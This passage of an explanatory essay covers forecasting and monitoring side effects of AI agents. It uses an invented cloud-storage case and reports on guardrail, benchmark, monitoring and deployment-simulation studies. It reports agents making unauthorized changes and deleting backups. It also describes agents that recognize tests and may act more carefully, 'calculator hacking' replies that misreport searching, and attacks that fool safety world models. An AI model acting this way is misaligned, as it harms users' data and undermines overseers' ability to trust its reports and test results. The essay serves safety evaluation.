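Most commands in a cloud account do the same thing every time, but some details depend on timing. When the agent turns off replication, small network delays may determine which of the newest files have already reached the second location. The forecaster can't predict which files will be missing there, but can estimate how many from the amount of data usually waiting to be copied.

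### Why coarse outcomes can still be predictable

The research group AI Impacts notes that people can often still predict something about a chaotic system, such as the statistics of its motion. For example, according to *Prediction* (2010), an office contains about 10²⁵ air molecules, and the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. But the air pressure is easy to predict.

The work by Israeli and Goldenfeld that Yampolskiy cites makes this idea exact for some very simple systems. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is either 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Some seem to allow no shortcut, so finding the state after a million steps requires computing every step.

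In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks and looked for simpler rules that the blocks follow. Under rule 146, for example, the individual cells look random. But if we divide the row into blocks of three, and give a block the value 1 only if all its cells are 1, the blocks follow rule 128. Under that rule, a block is 1 at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are 1 now. Any stretch of 1s therefore shrinks steadily from both ends, which is easy to predict.

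*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* gives a coarser description for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. It argues that such a description is more likely to exist as the blocks of cells get larger.

A coarser description isn't always simpler or useful, though. Coarsening rule 105 produces rule 150, which is about as complex. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that the researchers knew had been proven to have no shortcut, and its fully predictable coarse version is trivial. That version tracks a five-cell pattern that can appear only at the start, so the forecast for every later step is that the pattern is absent.

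A coarse description works only if any two detailed states that it treats as the same lead to the same coarse result. A forecaster can use this condition to check his categories, at least approximately. Suppose he tracks only the number of working safeguards. In the earlier invented figures, the chance of restoring last month's files was 95% without replication and 60% without the snapshots. Both accounts have one working safeguard but different chances of restoring the files, so the forecaster has to track which safeguard remains. He can still ignore the names of the files and the order in which the agent opened them.

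### Using a world model to check actions

Some developers have automated this kind of projection. Before an agent acts, a world model predicts what the action would change, and other software may then block the action. This world model is separate from any that the agent has learned internally.

Chen and colleagues built such a system, SafePred, for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its world model is a language model. It receives the current screen, the proposed action, the task, a list of safety policies, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. It then does three things:

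- It describes the immediate change to the screen and the longer-term effect on the task.
- It names any policies that the action would violate.
- If there is a violation, it suggests a safer action.

If the risk score is too high, SafePred blocks the action and the agent has to revise its action and plan. SafePred describes the longer-term effect in a few sentences instead of simulating a long series of future screens, because Chen and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable.

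They tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Test | Runs that followed the policies, without and with SafePred | Tasks completed, without and with SafePred |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | 87% and 99% | 22% and 35% |
| WASP | 54.8% and 97.6% | 63.1% and 97.6% |

These improvements are large, but they are little evidence about delayed side effects. WASP tests only attacks in which someone plants malicious instructions on a web page. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involved long-term risks, and on those SafePred raised compliance from 93.2% to 100%, a difference of three tasks. The agent also reached 100% when its instructions included a general safety warning, but it then completed almost none of the tasks. The paper reports that SafePred completed 35.0% of the 44 tasks, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks. The same figure is reported for OS-Harm as a whole, so it may be a copying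 error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests rarely include delayed or cumulative harm.

SafePred's definition of a long-term effect is also too narrow for the storage case. Its world model mainly assesses whether an action helps or hinders the task, and turning off replication clearly helps lower the bill. We could expect the system to flag the change only if it had a policy that protects the backups.

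An agent can have an accurate world model and still use it badly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models a simulator in which they could try an action before taking it. In the tasks that required a series of actions, such as pushing boxes or crossing a frozen lake, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment. Six of the nine models still did worse on average with the simulator than without it. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved slightly, and one model's average didn't change. Requiring the models to simulate before acting made the results even worse.

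The models ranged from using the simulator in about 7% of these tasks to using it in more than 99%. More use was associated with less success, though this may be partly because a confused model runs more simulations. Some models planned repeatedly without making progress. In questions about images, the models often used simulation to confirm a guess they had already made. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing them. In the storage case, the agent should therefore simulate all six pairs of measures, rather than only check whether its preferred pair is safe.

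These were mostly older models. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested newer ones and examined separately whether the predictions were reliable and whether agents acted on them properly. They compared agents with no predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction as advice, and agents whose actions the software could block. On office-style computer tasks, the scores for safety and task completion, out of 100, were:

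| Agent's model | No predictions | Advice | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 and 83.6 | 73.4 and 84.4 | 85.1 and 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 and 88.1 | 70.1 and 88.2 | 72.2 and 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 and 85.7 | 62.5 and 84.2 | 74.5 and 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 and 89.8 | 75.1 and 83.3 | 78.3 and 85.2 |

Advice made two of the four models less safe. Blocking made all four safer on the office tasks, but on simulated household tasks it raised the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful for only one model. Blocking also used about 6.3 times as much text as running without predictions on the office tasks, and 3.2 times as much on the household tasks.

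Zhao and colleagues found that a predictor's overall accuracy could be high even though it missed many of the risky actions. If 5 in 100 actions are risky, for example, a predictor that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time. Several models also became much worse at detecting risks beyond the first step, while their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. A forecaster should therefore check what share of risky actions a predictor catches at each number of steps ahead, as well as its overall accuracy.

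The other problem was how agents used the predictions. When agents asked for advice on the office tasks, they changed their next action about nine times in ten, but at most 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanation of each risk with irrelevant text, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose by 3.5 points and its completion fell by 10.5. They take this as evidence that agents don't rely on the content of the predictions. But the software still used the original judgments to decide what to block, so the result mainly shows that blocking can work without a useful explanation. When they also reversed the judgments, completion fell to 13.7, leaving agents few chances to cause harm, and safety rose to 90.1.

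Another test ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and used the actual result in place of a prediction. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, so checking each action individually didn't prevent all later violations. The storage case suggests one way this could happen. If the company tests turning off replication and deleting the snapshots on separate copies of the original account, each test leaves one working safeguard, but doing both on the same account leaves none.

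World models can also be a security risk. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can mislead them into predicting that a harmful command is safe.

### Choosing the horizon and the level of detail

The forecaster should choose a horizon for each question separately, because the consequences of a run can continue long after the agent stops. For replication, he might use these:

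| Question | Horizon | What to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Which command will the agent run next? | One step | The exact action |
| Will replication be off? | The 24-hour run | The final setting |
| Will the provider delete the second copy? | Seven days | Whether anyone turns replication on again in time |
| Will the company lose data? | A year | A probability, based partly on how often storage fails |

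The categories should be as coarse as possible while still separating outcomes the company would treat differently. For example, "one safeguard remains" is too coarse if the company cares which one. If any loss from the payroll folder would be equally serious, the categories don't need to list every missing file.

The person predicting side effects should predict exact steps only up to the next observation, and should schedule observations before irreversible changes. Checking the account just before the agent deletes the snapshots is more useful than checking just afterwards. For replication, a check on the sixth day could still save the second copy.

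A longer or more detailed projection is worth making only if it improves the forecast. If a 20-step simulation predicts the loss of backups no better than the rate at which similar agents have lost them, the forecaster should use the rate.

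## Estimating from tests how often side effects occur

Projecting the consequences of a subgoal shows what the company would lose if the storage agent removed both safeguards. To estimate how likely that is, the forecaster can start from a base rate, the share of comparable runs in which the same outcome occurs. If 12 of 400 comparable runs lose data, the base rate is 3%. Deciding which runs are comparable is the hard part. Published rates of side effects range from about 4% to about 60%, and much of the difference comes from how researchers chose the tasks and what they counted as side effects.

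### A rate from office tasks

The 201 office tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough* form a benchmark called SABench. Each of 11 models attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. The agent made an unauthorized change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. Without the ambiguous tasks, the second figure falls to 4.1%.

In one task, a user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint by email. The ticket system also has an open ticket about the same complaint. Four of the 11 models also commented on the ticket, which the benchmark counts as an unauthorized change.

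Every task contains a trap of this sort. The researchers used four kinds:

| Trap | Example | Runs with an unauthorized change |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Two emails fit the user's description | 38.8% |
| Overreach | A related ticket invites extra work | 11.0% |
| Wrong target | A newer email resembles the right one | 7.8% |
| Cascade | Moving a meeting could send notices to outsiders | 6.5% |

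Every model had instructions to ask a question if a request was ambiguous, but in 38.8% of the ambiguous runs the agent changed something first.

The researchers also varied what surrounded the object that the user wanted changed. They report about twice as many unauthorized changes when that object belonged to a series or thread, or had linked records in other tools. However, their figures also allow a calculation for the unambiguous tasks alone, shown in the last column:

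| Surroundings | All tasks | Ambiguous tasks | Unambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated object | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Outsiders may see the change | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Part of a series or thread | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |
| Linked records in other tools | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |

Linked tools didn't raise the rate when the request was clear. The doubling comes entirely from ambiguous requests, which were far riskier when the object was connected to others. A forecaster should therefore worry most about vague requests in complicated accounts. "Remove the old snapshots" is fairly safe if the account has one set, but much less safe if several teams keep their own.

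The average also combines models with very different rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorized changes in 5.5% of runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9%. Part of Gemini's advantage may come from caution, because on unambiguous tasks it also asked a question instead of doing the work more often than any other model (17.3%).

Changing the instructions changes the rate too. On 115 of the tasks, the researchers told three models to stop and ask before sending anything outside the company or changing anything the user hadn't named. This cut unauthorized changes by 52–71%, but it also cut the share of runs that met the goal by 13–17 percentage points. If the company adds such a rule to its storage agent's instructions, rates measured without the rule will overestimate how often the agent causes side effects.

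Finally, the rate depends on which changes people consider unauthorized. Counting only changes that outsiders can see lowers it from 15.2% to 7.6%. Three people reviewed 106 changes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached no clear majority on 28, and their majority verdict matched the benchmark's on 72 of the other 78.

### Why other benchmarks give other rates

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* introduces AuthorizationBench and reports that agents overstepped their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Four models each attempted 286 tasks at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses.

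The researchers collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, turned each into a task, and then wrote 242 variations. The 19.2% is therefore the rate in situations that resemble known failures. In 118 of the tasks, someone has also planted malicious instructions or a forged permission, but those tasks don't explain the high rate. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with malicious material and in 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or a tedious official procedure.

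In *VERIHARM-BENCH*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure for programming agents, which completed their task and also caused a specific harm in 58.2% of runs. One task asks for a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines. The researchers added a requirement that running the script several times must not append the same lines again. An agent met this requirement by emptying the source file, which nobody had asked it to change.

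Chen and colleagues searched for such tasks, starting with 200 harmless programming tasks. One model made a small change to a task and wrote a test for a particular harm, and then an agent attempted the changed task. If the agent succeeded and caused the harm, the researchers kept the task. Otherwise the first model tried again, up to five times in total. This produced 1,046 tasks. The researchers then tested four stronger models on the 150 tasks that judge models rated highest.

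Every task in the final set is thus one on which some agent had already caused the harm, so using the 58.2% as a base rate would overstate how often agents cause harm. The figure does show that stronger models often repeat the mistakes of weaker ones.

The three benchmarks differ in what they count as well as in how they chose their tasks:

| | SABench | AuthorizationBench | VeriHarm-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
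| How researchers chose the tasks | Each contains a trap | Each resembles a documented failure | An agent had already caused the harm |
| What counts | Any unauthorized change | Overstepping actions named in advance | One harm, visible at the end of the run |
| Share of all runs | 15.2% | 19.2% | At least 58.2% |
| Share of successful runs | 12.8% | 19.1% | About 61% |

Differences between models can't explain the whole gap. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, overstepped in about 15% of its runs on AuthorizationBench but completed the task and caused the harm in 50.7% of its runs on VeriHarm-Bench. A model has a rate of side effects only for a given set of tasks and a given rule for counting, so neither number is its general rate.

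The rates may also be too low in some respects. AuthorizationBench misses any overstepping that its researchers didn't name in advance. VeriHarm-Bench counts only one kind of harm per run and misses any change that the agent reverses before the run ends.

The harness also affects how often agents overstep. On AuthorizationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in one harness and 18.9% in another. More reasoning made almost no difference on average: the rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Consulting the user may not have caused the difference, since this comparison wasn't an experiment. The simulated user also always answered and always refused to approve overstepping, so a company that runs its storage agent overnight, when nobody answers, can't assume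 the same rate.

### Searching for failures

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, show how much searching for instructions that lead to harm can change a test's result. For two agents, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Operator, they ran ordinary computer tasks, such as managing files or changing settings, five times each with the original wording and kept only the tasks that never led to harm. Other models then rewrote the instructions. If the agent still did no harm, these models studied what it had done and tried another wording, up to ten times. Each new wording had to remain a realistic request with a safe interpretation.

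For tasks involving the operating system, the search produced harm from 72.5% of the starting prompts with Haiku and 81.6% with Operator. At least one prompt for every task eventually led to harm, so the search had a "success rate" of 100% across tasks, even though the observed rate of harm was zero with the tasks' original wording.

Neither number is a base rate. Five clean runs of a task are compatible with a true rate of up to 45%, so the original wording may not have been completely safe. The 100% figure depends on how long the search continued. In the search behind VeriHarm-Bench, for example, one model found a harmful version at the first attempt in 21.1% of cases and within five attempts in 70.6%. More attempts would probably have raised the figure further, even though the agents would have been no more dangerous.

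The published transfer rates can also be mistaken for the chance of harm in a single run. Jones and colleagues tried 117 successful prompts three times on each of seven other agents, and found harm at least once for 35% to 54% of the prompts, depending on the agent. An agent that causes harm in 20% of runs has a 49% chance of causing it at least once in three runs.

The automatic judge sometimes flagged harm that human reviewers did not confirm. With Claude 4.5 Opus and a set of especially risky operating-system prompts, the judge flagged harm for 93.3% of the prompts, while the reviewers confirmed harm for 56.7%.

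Even so, a search finds things that ordinary testing might miss for years. One recurring pattern was a vague request to clean something up, which led the agent to delete too much. That is close to the storage task. A forecaster who learns of this pattern still needs two more numbers to get a frequency:

frequency = share of real requests that fit the pattern × chance of harm in such a request

If one request in 2,000 fits the pattern and half of those lead to harm, the pattern causes harm in 0.025% of uses. The search helps estimate how often matching requests lead to harm, but the share of requests that match has to come from records of what people actually ask for.

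### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the company's cloud provider wants to offer the storage agent to all its customers. It tests the agent 300 times on realistic replicas of their accounts, and no run loses data. If the true probability of data loss is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

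(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The limit is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives approximately this limit. If customers use the agent 10,000 times, the test results are still compatible with about 100 cases of data loss.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit | Cases this allows in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
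| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The upper limit is the highest rate that the test hasn't made implausible, not a forecast that 100 customers will lose data. A common formula for a single best estimate after K events in N runs is (K + ½) / (N + 1), which here gives 0.17%, or about 17 cases in 10,000 uses. That estimate depends on an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test, and the assumption strongly affects the result when no events were observed.

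Testing can easily miss a rare failure that later happens in practice. If the true rate of data loss is 1 in 10,000 runs, there is a 97% chance that 300 test runs will all be clean, and a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 later uses will lose data.

The calculation also assumes that each run provides separate evidence. Suppose the provider ran the agent ten times on each of 30 accounts, and whether it loses data depends almost entirely on the account. The 300 runs then provide little more information than 30 would, and the upper limit is close to 10%. SABench has a similar problem because its 201 tasks come from 47 templates. Its researchers therefore treated the templates as the independent units when calculating their margins of error, which gives a range of 2.2% to 6.4% for the 4.1% figure.

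A forecaster should also leave out runs in which the side effect couldn't have happened, such as the company's 200 runs with a lock on replication.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Running the agent 30,000 times is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate from smaller tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a request can have some chance of causing a failure even if it doesn't cause one when tested. For example, it may produce the unwanted behaviour in one run out of 1,000. They call this chance the request's *elicitation probability*, p.

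Most requests have a very low p, and much of the risk often comes from a few with a high one. The method forecasts how high p will be for the worst request among n requests, where n is much larger than the number tested. It first converts each probability to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher p gives a higher ψ. The method then assumes that, for the riskiest requests, the score that only one request in n exceeds lies on a straight line:

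ln(1/n) = aψ + b

The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger values of n. The method comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. The straight line corresponds to one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

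For an invented example, suppose the provider tests the storage agent on 1,000 combinations of account and request. One in 100 has a probability of data loss above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. A straight line through these two points gives:

| One combination in | Has a probability of data loss above | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
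| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by 0.75 in this example, so p keeps rising but by a smaller factor each time.

Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than that. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous here than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

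The method's three main assumptions are that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, that the test is large enough to show the shape of the tail, and that this shape stays the same beyond the test. None of these holds if customers start using the agent on a new kind of account. The forecast can also change a lot with a different sample, because it relies on only ten scores.

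This method would be hard to apply to a storage agent. In most of their experiments, the researchers read the probability of a particular text directly from the model, which takes a single calculation. Data loss may result from twenty steps in a live environment, so the provider would have to run each of the 1,000 combinations many times. Measuring a probability near 0.1% takes several thousand runs per combination, or millions in total. A version that needs less computation could start the model just before an important decision and read the probability of one command, such as the one that turns off replication, but it would miss losses that arise in other ways.

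### Replaying real requests

A company whose agent is already in use can take test cases from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI did this with ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an older model, removed identifying information and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply. Another model checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies showing each kind became the forecast for the new model. After the release, the researchers applied the same checks to the new model's conversations with users.

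This avoids the main problem with the benchmarks above, because nobody picks the conversations for being difficult. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with a set of prompts that had caused misbehaviour in the past. In 13 cases, the real frequency of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7, which is barely better than chance.

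A much simpler method did surprisingly well. It assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one did. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better on average. The table gives four of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Previous model's real rate | Simulation's forecast | New model's real rate |
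|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The simulation was more accurate for the first two categories, and the old rate was more accurate for the last two. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The old rate is therefore hard to improve on when rates change little, but it can't predict a change. For hate, it would have forecast 17.8 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate rose to 39.0.

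The comparison was fair but imperfect. The researchers registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4 was released. After the release, but before looking at the real results, they improved the simulation and revised the forecasts. They later found errors in the figures for both rival methods, and correcting those errors made the simulation look worse by comparison.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers compared simulated and real replies from the same model and found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than from the choice of conversations. Without those differences, the largest error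 in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

This is a serious concern for agents, because their actions depend on files, networks and other services. In a separate experiment with programming agents, another model simulated the tools' responses. A judge saw each simulated run paired with a real one and had to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulation only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, or about chance, once the tool simulator had the original run, a copy of the code from the time of that run, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The storage company would similarly need a replica with realistic permissions, delays and error messages as well as copies of the files.

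For the typical category, the real rate changed more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, though updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this. Last month's rate is usually a better starting point than an average over a year.

Simulation can still miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of including it. The method also produces only the next reply, so it can miss harm that develops over a long run.

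### When the agent recognizes a test

All these estimates assume that the agent behaves the same way in a test as in real use. An agent that recognizes a test may behave more carefully, which would make the measured rate too low. The measured rate could also be too high if an agent thinks the backups are fake and so doesn't protect them.

To measure how recognizable tests are, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from every type of conventional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The format often made the test recognizable, for example an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". In tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, the model's reasoning explicitly mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with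 0.018% of real conversations. The simulated conversations were much closer to the real ones, within a factor of 2.6 on every measure.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not notice one unprompted and act differently, so the 98.9% doesn't mean that nearly all test results are wrong. But even a partial effect can make a large test much less informative. Suppose that in 270 of the 300 clean runs, the storage agent is careful only because it notices the test. Then only the other 30 runs are evidence about its normal behaviour, and the upper limit on how often it loses data rises from 1% to nearly 10%.

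A larger test of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because the agent would recognize the additional runs too. The forecaster can make the replica harder to recognize by copying real folder names, dates and message histories, and avoiding obvious labels such as "test-account". He can also check whether runs in which the agent mentions a test have fewer side effects than the rest. A large difference would suggest that the test underestimates side effects, but finding none would be only weak evidence that it doesn't, since an agent may notice a test without mentioning it.

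### Adjusting the rate for the storage agent

Once the provider has a trustworthy test, it still has to adjust the rate for the accounts on which customers will use the agent. Earlier evidence suggests separating accounts by whether the permitted measures are enough, because agents take more shortcuts when the official procedure fails. In an invented test, the provider runs the agent on 200 different accounts:

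| Account | Runs in the test | Runs that removed both safeguards | Share of real accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has idle machines | 100 | 4 | 90% |
| Has no idle machines | 100 | 30 | 10% |

The overall rate in the test is 34 out of 200, or 17%. But accounts without idle machines make up a much larger share of the test than of real accounts. Weighting each group's rate by its share of real accounts gives 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 30% = 6.6%. This is the right figure for a provider that wants to know what share of its customers will lose both safeguards.

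The company in the example has idle machines, so its own forecast should start from 4%. With only 100 runs in that group, a 95% range for the true rate is about 1% to 10%.

The forecaster might want to use only runs that match even more closely, such as those on accounts of the same size with the same wording of the request. Suppose there are only ten such runs and none of them removed both safeguards. The upper limit for those ten is 26%, so on their own they are weaker evidence about the company's account than the 100 looser matches. He should keep the 4% as his starting point unless he has a specific reason to think that size or wording matters. If he does, he should run more tests on accounts like the company's.

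## Revising the forecast during the task and checking it afterwards

Before a run, the forecaster has to rely on what the agent usually does. Once the run starts, he can also watch what the agent is doing and revise the forecast while there is still time to save the backups.

### Updating after the first steps

Suppose the forecaster considers only two ways the storage agent might choose, largest saving first and most reversible first, and gives each a probability of 50%. In the comparison of the six pairs, with a target of $7,000, a largest-saving-first agent always removes both safeguards and a reversible-first agent never does. The forecast probability of losing both is therefore 50%.

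The agent then opens the replication settings before doing anything else. Suppose 90% of largest-saving agents would start there, but only 10% of reversible-first agents. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent takes the largest saving first is now

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The forecast for losing both safeguards rises from 50% to 90%, although the agent hasn't changed anything yet.

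The calculation is simpler with odds, which start at 1 to 1. Opening the replication settings is nine times as likely for a largest-saving agent, so the odds become 9 to 1. Each later step multiplies them again. If the agent next looks up which machines are idle, which is four times as likely for a reversible-first agent, the odds fall to 9 to 4 and the forecast falls to about 69%.

Each multiplier has to take into account the steps before it. For example, almost any agent that opens the replication settings will read the price shown there, so reading the price adds little evidence beyond opening the settings.

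The 90% and 10% could be estimated from trial runs on a replica, but small trials make them uncertain. If reversible-first agents opened the replication settings first in 2 of 20 trial runs, their true rate could plausibly be 30%. With 30% in place of 10%, the forecast rises only to 75%.

The forecaster should also raise his estimate when a step fails, even if the agent has done nothing suspicious. If the data transfer breaks down, an agent that meant to use only reversible measures has lost one of its two harmless options. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents took forbidden shortcuts about nine times as often when the official procedure was blocked.

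Sometimes the agent does something unlikely under either method, such as reading another department's account. If the step had a probability of 0.2% under one method and 0.1% under the other, Bayes' rule still moves the forecast from 50% to 67% or 33%, depending on which method made the step more likely. But the agent is more likely to be using some other method, so the forecaster should go back to his list of subgoals.

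### Judging the path so far

Suppose the agent gets administrator rights, shortens how long the company keeps snapshots, and turns off replication. A human administrator might do any one of these on an ordinary day. Together they leave the company without backups, and a monitor that checks one command at a time could approve all three.

Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, attributes such failures to a mismatch between what people authorize (a task), what software checks (single operations) and where the harm appears (the outcome). A user could approve 47 operations in a row without seeing where they lead. OpenAI came to a similar view after incidents with a long-running model led it to pause the model's internal use. It now monitors whole trajectories to answer the question, "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

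In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested how well single steps reveal that a run has drifted from the task the user authorized. Every step in their test runs used legitimate tools, but some runs drifted. They tried nine measures of how suspicious a step looked, each with three language models. The best combination scored 73.5%, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Having a language model rate each run against the authorized task instead scored 97% to 99%. Part of this gain may come from classifying complete runs, which contain more information than single steps.

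A forecaster needs a judgment before the run is over, so they also built a monitor that works step by step. It first lists what the task requires and what evidence would show that each part is done. After every step, a language model describes what the agent did in fixed categories, and a formula updates three scores:

| Score | What it tracks | A warning sign in the storage case |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Whether the agent stays within what it may do | It changes how long the company keeps snapshots |
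| Goal | Whether it is still pursuing the user's aim | It keeps cutting after the bill reaches $7,000 |
| Evidence | Whether its claims rest on something it has seen | It assumes that another backup exists |

Because the scores carry over from step to step, several small deviations can add up to an alarm. The monitor's F1 score was above 93% on all three sets of tasks with the two larger models tested. F1 combines the share of drifting runs the monitor finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

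The monitor did less well with agents that kept going after finishing the task, or that only appeared to do the required work. In those cases, its success depended on whether an outside observer could tell that the task was complete. The monitor is therefore better suited to the 30% request, since anyone can check a bill against $7,000, whereas "as low as possible" has no clear end point. He and colleagues also assume that an attacker has influenced the agent, so their results are weaker evidence about agents that drift while following their own subgoals.

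### Asking again when one task becomes another

An agent can keep its original goal and still do work that nobody authorized. *When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) proposes that an agent should need new permission whenever its task changes materially. The system around the agent should decide, because an agent trying to finish has a reason to decide in its own favour.

Soto separates failures of "task lineage" from failures of "scope identification" and argues that they need different controls. In the storage case, a lineage failure could be an agent that finds too little waste to cut and starts removing backups, as if permission for the first task covered the second. A scope failure could be an agent that mistakes another team's snapshots for ones in its own company's account. Asking for permission again helps when the task changes, but it may not help when the agent has picked the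 wrong snapshots, because the agent has no reason to ask. The software therefore has to check who owns them.

The company has to decide beforehand what counts as a material change. For the storage agent, it could require renewed permission before the agent

- uses an account or access right that it didn't have at the start
- touches anything that belongs to another team
- turns off a safeguard
- makes a change that nobody can undo

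The forecaster's map of dependencies helps with the last of these, since replication is easy to restore for a week and much harder after that. The request for permission should also describe the whole sequence of steps. For example, a request to delete 40 old snapshots sounds harmless unless the manager also knows that replication is now off.

### The cost of interruptions

Every request for permission takes somebody's time and may delay the work. If the storage agent asks a question at 11 p.m. and nobody reads it until 8 a.m., the agent loses nine of its 24 hours. Stopping to ask can also leave work unfinished, as it did for agents in *Task Success Is Not Enough*.

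A simple comparison can show when a question is worth asking. Let p be the probability of the loss, L its cost, q the chance that the person who answers would prevent it, and c the cost of the interruption. Asking pays if

p × q × L > c

Suppose losing both safeguards would cost the company $20,000 on average, a manager who reads the request carefully would prevent the loss 80% of the time, and each interruption costs $200. Asking is worthwhile whenever the probability of losing both safeguards is above 1.25%, so at 90% the agent should stop and ask.

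But q depends on how often the agent asks. GitLab's *Earn autonomy with evidence* warns that habit and volume turn review into rubber-stamping, and says that a checkpoint nobody really uses is worse than none. If the manager has approved 40 harmless requests that day and would now catch only 5% of bad ones, the break-even probability rises to 20%. A forecast of 4% would then be too low to justify asking, although it would be high enough if the manager were attentive.

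Automatic monitoring interrupts people less, but it also raises false alarms. Suppose 40 in 1,000 runs are on course to lose both safeguards, and a monitor flags 95% of those and 4% of the rest. It raises 38 correct alarms and about 38 false ones. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, says its own monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work. The monitor reviews actions while the agent keeps working, so it doesn't cause delays, but a quick deletion might be finished before the alarm. The guide still recommends human approval for consequential actions.

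The company can reduce the delay by having the agent shut down the idle machines and move the rarely used data while it waits for an answer about the snapshots. If those measures save at least $7,000, the agent no longer needs the answer.

### The test-token case

Two real incidents from 2026 show how this kind of forecasting might have worked. In both, an agent had a task it couldn't complete in the permitted way.

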